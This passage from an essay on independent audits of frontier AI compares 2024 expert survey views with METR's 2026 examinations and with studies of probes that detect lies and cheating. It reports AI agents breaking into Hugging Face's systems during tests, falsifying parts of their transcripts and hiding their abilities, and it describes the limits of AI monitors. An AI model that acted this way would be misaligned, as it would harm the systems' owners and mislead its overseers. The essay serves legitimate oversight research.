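> 3. Should the law require this audit? (Yes, yes but with less access or a shorter wait, yes but with more access or a longer wait, no, I don't know)
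> 4. If the same money and staff could pay for either this audit or better protection of the company's model weights, which should come first? (The audit, the protection, I don't know)

The first two questions would separate effectiveness from feasibility. An expert who answers "greatly" and then "10 per cent" thinks audits work but doubts that anyone can supply them in time. The 2024 survey could not record that combination. The third question would show whether opponents reject all audits or only this one. The fourth would measure priority better than another row of ratings because it makes respondents give something up.

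Researchers could then vary the details, for example by asking half the respondents about a two-week audit with black-box access, which would delay a release much less. If 90 per cent supported that version and 60 per cent the longer one, legislators would learn how much less support a more thorough audit has. With a sample of 76, however, each half would have only 38 people, and a difference of less than about 20 points could easily be due to chance. There may not be enough specialists for a much larger experiment, so it would be more practical to show everyone both versions in random order and compare each person's two answers.

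The question also needs testing. According to AI Impacts, the organisers of the forecasting surveys first had volunteers think aloud as they answered, to find out how they understood each question. A few such sessions might show that some people take "retrain a copy" to mean that the auditor leaves with the weights, in which case they would be objecting to a security risk that the proposed audit does not involve.

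## How experts' feasibility ratings compare with the audits of 2026

The 98 per cent feasibility figure comes from specialists who, in 2024, had to imagine an audit of a frontier model under ideal conditions. By late 2026, outsiders had carried out several real examinations of frontier companies. The nonprofit METR did much of that work, so it shows what one experienced team could do, and a typical audit firm may not manage as much.

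Each of METR's examinations differed somewhat from the audits that the 2023 and 2024 surveys asked about, which take place before a company deploys a model. METR assessed AI agents already working inside companies, reviewed what one company had written about its own risks, and investigated an incident.

### What four companies let METR see

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The study took place between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited text in which a model works through a problem). The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI.

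METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected that to change substantially within months.

The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can test frontier models. These four competitors took part voluntarily, whereas respondents in 2024 had to assume that companies had a legal duty to do so. The pilot also covered companies' internal use of AI, for which experts in 2023 supported strict checks less strongly than for public releases.

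The terms of publication were less impressive. No company could veto the joint report, but each decided which of its own unpublished information could appear in it. A company could also leave the pilot without public notice at any point before approving the use of that information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had started and withdrawn. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without mention.

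METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a legislator can't use the report to tell which of the four had the weakest safeguards. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected these decisions. Its account suggests that the pressure Bak-Coleman described is real and that changing who pays evaluators would not remove it.

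### More access, but more redactions

Outsiders can also examine a company's own claims about risk. METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report.

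Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers became less confident in Anthropic's monitoring after seeing evidence the company withheld from the public. The internal version contained examples that made the monitoring look weaker than it did in the public version, so someone who read only the public version would have come away too confident. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

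In October Anthropic went further and gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). In November METR published a "high-access" assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

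This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its broadest conclusions and disclose the redactions. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure which was right. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it.

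The redactions may be due more to the audit's subject than to the auditor's level of access, because the speed of a company's research is an obvious trade secret. Still, auditors who see more secrets are likely to write reports that outsiders are less able to check. None of the policy surveys asked experts to choose between deeper access for auditors and a fuller public report.

Deeper access let METR challenge Anthropic on a specific point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Experts in the thresholds survey wanted outsiders to be able to verify such crossings, but METR did not confirm this one even with extensive unpublished data. The review came out on 5 November,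 nearly four months after the date it assessed, which would be far too late for a pre-release check.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The law did not require OpenAI to bring in outsiders or even to report the break-in. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho explain that California's definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow to cover it.

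OpenAI nevertheless invited three researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They had seven agreed questions to answer, including what the agents had done, how they had cooperated and why they had joined the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

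The extra days let the researchers correct a mistake they would have missed in the two days planned. On the second visit, they clarified how OpenAI had put the data together, and on the third they received a more complete set of transcripts. They learned only then that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people. He thinks a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none. The OpenAI case partly supports this, since the researchers needed staff to explain the data, but they also learned a great deal from the documents.

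METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. That amount alone is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a whole AAL-1 audit. The investigation involved an unusual amount of evidence, so the figure doesn't prove the estimate wrong. But a university team could not easily have done the same work without free use of the models, and METR got that from the company it was investigating.

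The agreed questions also left out much of what a governance audit would examine. The researchers did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so readers can't judge from their report how likely a repeat is. Goyal and colleagues add that the researchers could not query the main model involved. OpenAI also limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private report contained more than 100.

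The agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, and a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data.

### Using AI to read the evidence

According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). If each had been only one million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, three people reading for eight hours every day would have needed more than seven years to read them all. The researchers used AI agents instead, and OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute so they could finish.

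METR describes these AI readers as often unreliable. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It had also powered some of the agents in OpenAI's test. The researchers had no protection against an AI reader that deliberately misled them.

Hall and Thompson tested how well several models detected misbehaviour in transcripts that people had already checked. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of transcripts without misbehaviour, the best models caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task. They also caught about 80 per cent of cases of agents hiding their abilities, although researchers had told the agents to underperform in most of those cases.

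Suppose an auditor has 1,000 transcripts, and agents hide their abilities in ten of them. At those rates, the AI would find eight of the ten and wrongly flag about 50 others. The auditor could check all of the roughly 58 flagged transcripts by hand but would still miss two cases. The method is therefore good enough for estimating how common a behaviour is, but a poor basis for certifying that it never happened.

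Companies have the same problem with their own records. Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and the company noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR.

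Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for an outside review had evidently been useful in itself. An auditor could repeat part of a search that large but would have to trust the company for much of it, including its claim that those were all the transcripts.

### How much access an auditor needs

In negotiations over audits, companies and auditors argue mostly about access. Goyal and colleagues tested what access is worth compared with two other resources, data and computing power. Their "auditor" was a probe, a small neural network that they trained on examples with known answers. They then varied what it received:

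- Access began with the model's final output. Higher levels added the model's raw scores or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations that lead to the output.
- Data meant the number of queries and responses the probe could learn from.
- Computing power meant the size of the probe.

They ran each combination 64 times on each of three simulated audits.

The first audit measured a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model gives men an average score of 0.6 and women 0.5, the gap is 0.1. The second checked whether a developer was passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The third used the probe to classify whether a language model's reply was a lie.

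For cheating and lies, the researchers measured success by AUROC. In lie detection, this is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Simulated audit | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
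| Fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with medium or large probes | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Cheating by the developer | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises AUROC by about 0.19 in all | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little, beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies | Four language models | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

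The most useful resource depended on the task. A fairness gap appears in a model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to measure it. This supports the independent auditors in 2021 who thought a bias audit did not require a system's code.

The probe could not detect a cheating developer when it was given only the model's yes-or-no prediction. It scored about 0.50, no better than chance, however much data or computing power it had, because the false answer was one the model might plausibly have given.

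In lie detection, data could replace some access but not all of it. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and the hidden layer closest to the output. A company that refuses to show a model's full workings could therefore offer that one layer and give up little. The same offer would be less adequate for detecting cheating, where the layer closest to the input added another 0.05. The value of access also varied between language models. Full access added 0.21 to the score for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, where the probe scored 0.91 from the replies alone.

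Even the best lie detectors did badly on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and the probes for two of the models did no better than chance on one kind of lie. More data often made this worse, probably because the probe learned the peculiarities of its training examples. This is discouraging for auditors of frontier models, who most want to catch deception that nobody has seen before.

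The exact figures won't apply to frontier AI. The classifiers took only five numbers as input, and the largest language model had 72 billion parameters and answered benchmark questions. The published contour charts also use the best of the 64 runs for each combination, so an auditor with one attempt should expect worse results. A better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources.

"Computing power" in this experiment was also unrelated to the $400,000 of model use in the Hugging Face investigation, where the AI had to read an enormous amount of text. Goyal and colleagues show that a law that specifies only the level of access may give auditors the wrong resources, but they don't show what an audit of OpenAI or Anthropic would need.

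### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a well-resourced audit reduces risk only if someone acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for company responses to 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86 per cent) had no adequate public response from the company.

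An adequate response meant a specific and proportionate step, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, which the company had publicly linked to the finding. Under this strict standard, a company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Some companies may also never have read an academic report they had not commissioned, but they would be less likely to overlook an audit they had paid for. The share of findings that companies ignored is therefore probably lower than 86 per cent.

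A company may also revise its account of a risk without changing anything else. In May, METR (2026) updated its review of a section in Anthropic's February risk report because it expected the company to amend that section. An amended report is useful to readers, but it would not by itself meet the Belfer Center's standard.

Governments did little to fill the gap. The Belfer Center looked for policy effects from a wider set of 211 adverse findings. It documented effects for 40, only one of which involved binding action. It proposes formal procedures for responding to findings and following up, much as auditors in 2021 had wanted companies to commit to fixing problems.

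### Which survey judgments hold up

The experts in 2024 were right that outsiders can test frontier models. But in these cases nobody demonstrated the kind of audit most respondents rated, one that finishes before a release and could delay it. METR designed its four-company pilot to repeat periodically, with no link to release dates.

The experts surveyed gave audits their highest rating for reducing CBRN risks, which the 2026 work also can't confirm. METR's assessments were mainly about misalignment and the automation of AI research. Much of that work is motivated by the danger of loss of control, which was not one of the survey's four risks.

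The cases support some respondents' complaint in 2024 that standards were missing. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers who went to OpenAI, thinks companies' claims about loss of control are still too vague for anyone to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants outsiders to investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the risk and the evaluators. On this view, much of METR's work was closer to research than to auditing.

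Staffing is the hardest limit to judge from so few cases. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. That seems excessive for an investigation with seven questions, but reasonable for an audit of a whole company. Three people completed the OpenAI investigation in four weeks, from first visit to publication, with free computing power and the company's cooperation. Yearly audits of every large developer would need many such teams, including some for companies that don't want to be audited.

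In 2023, experts supported publication with an exception for trade secrets and serious risks. Judging by Anthropic's redactions in November 2026, that exception probably covers more than a few technical details.
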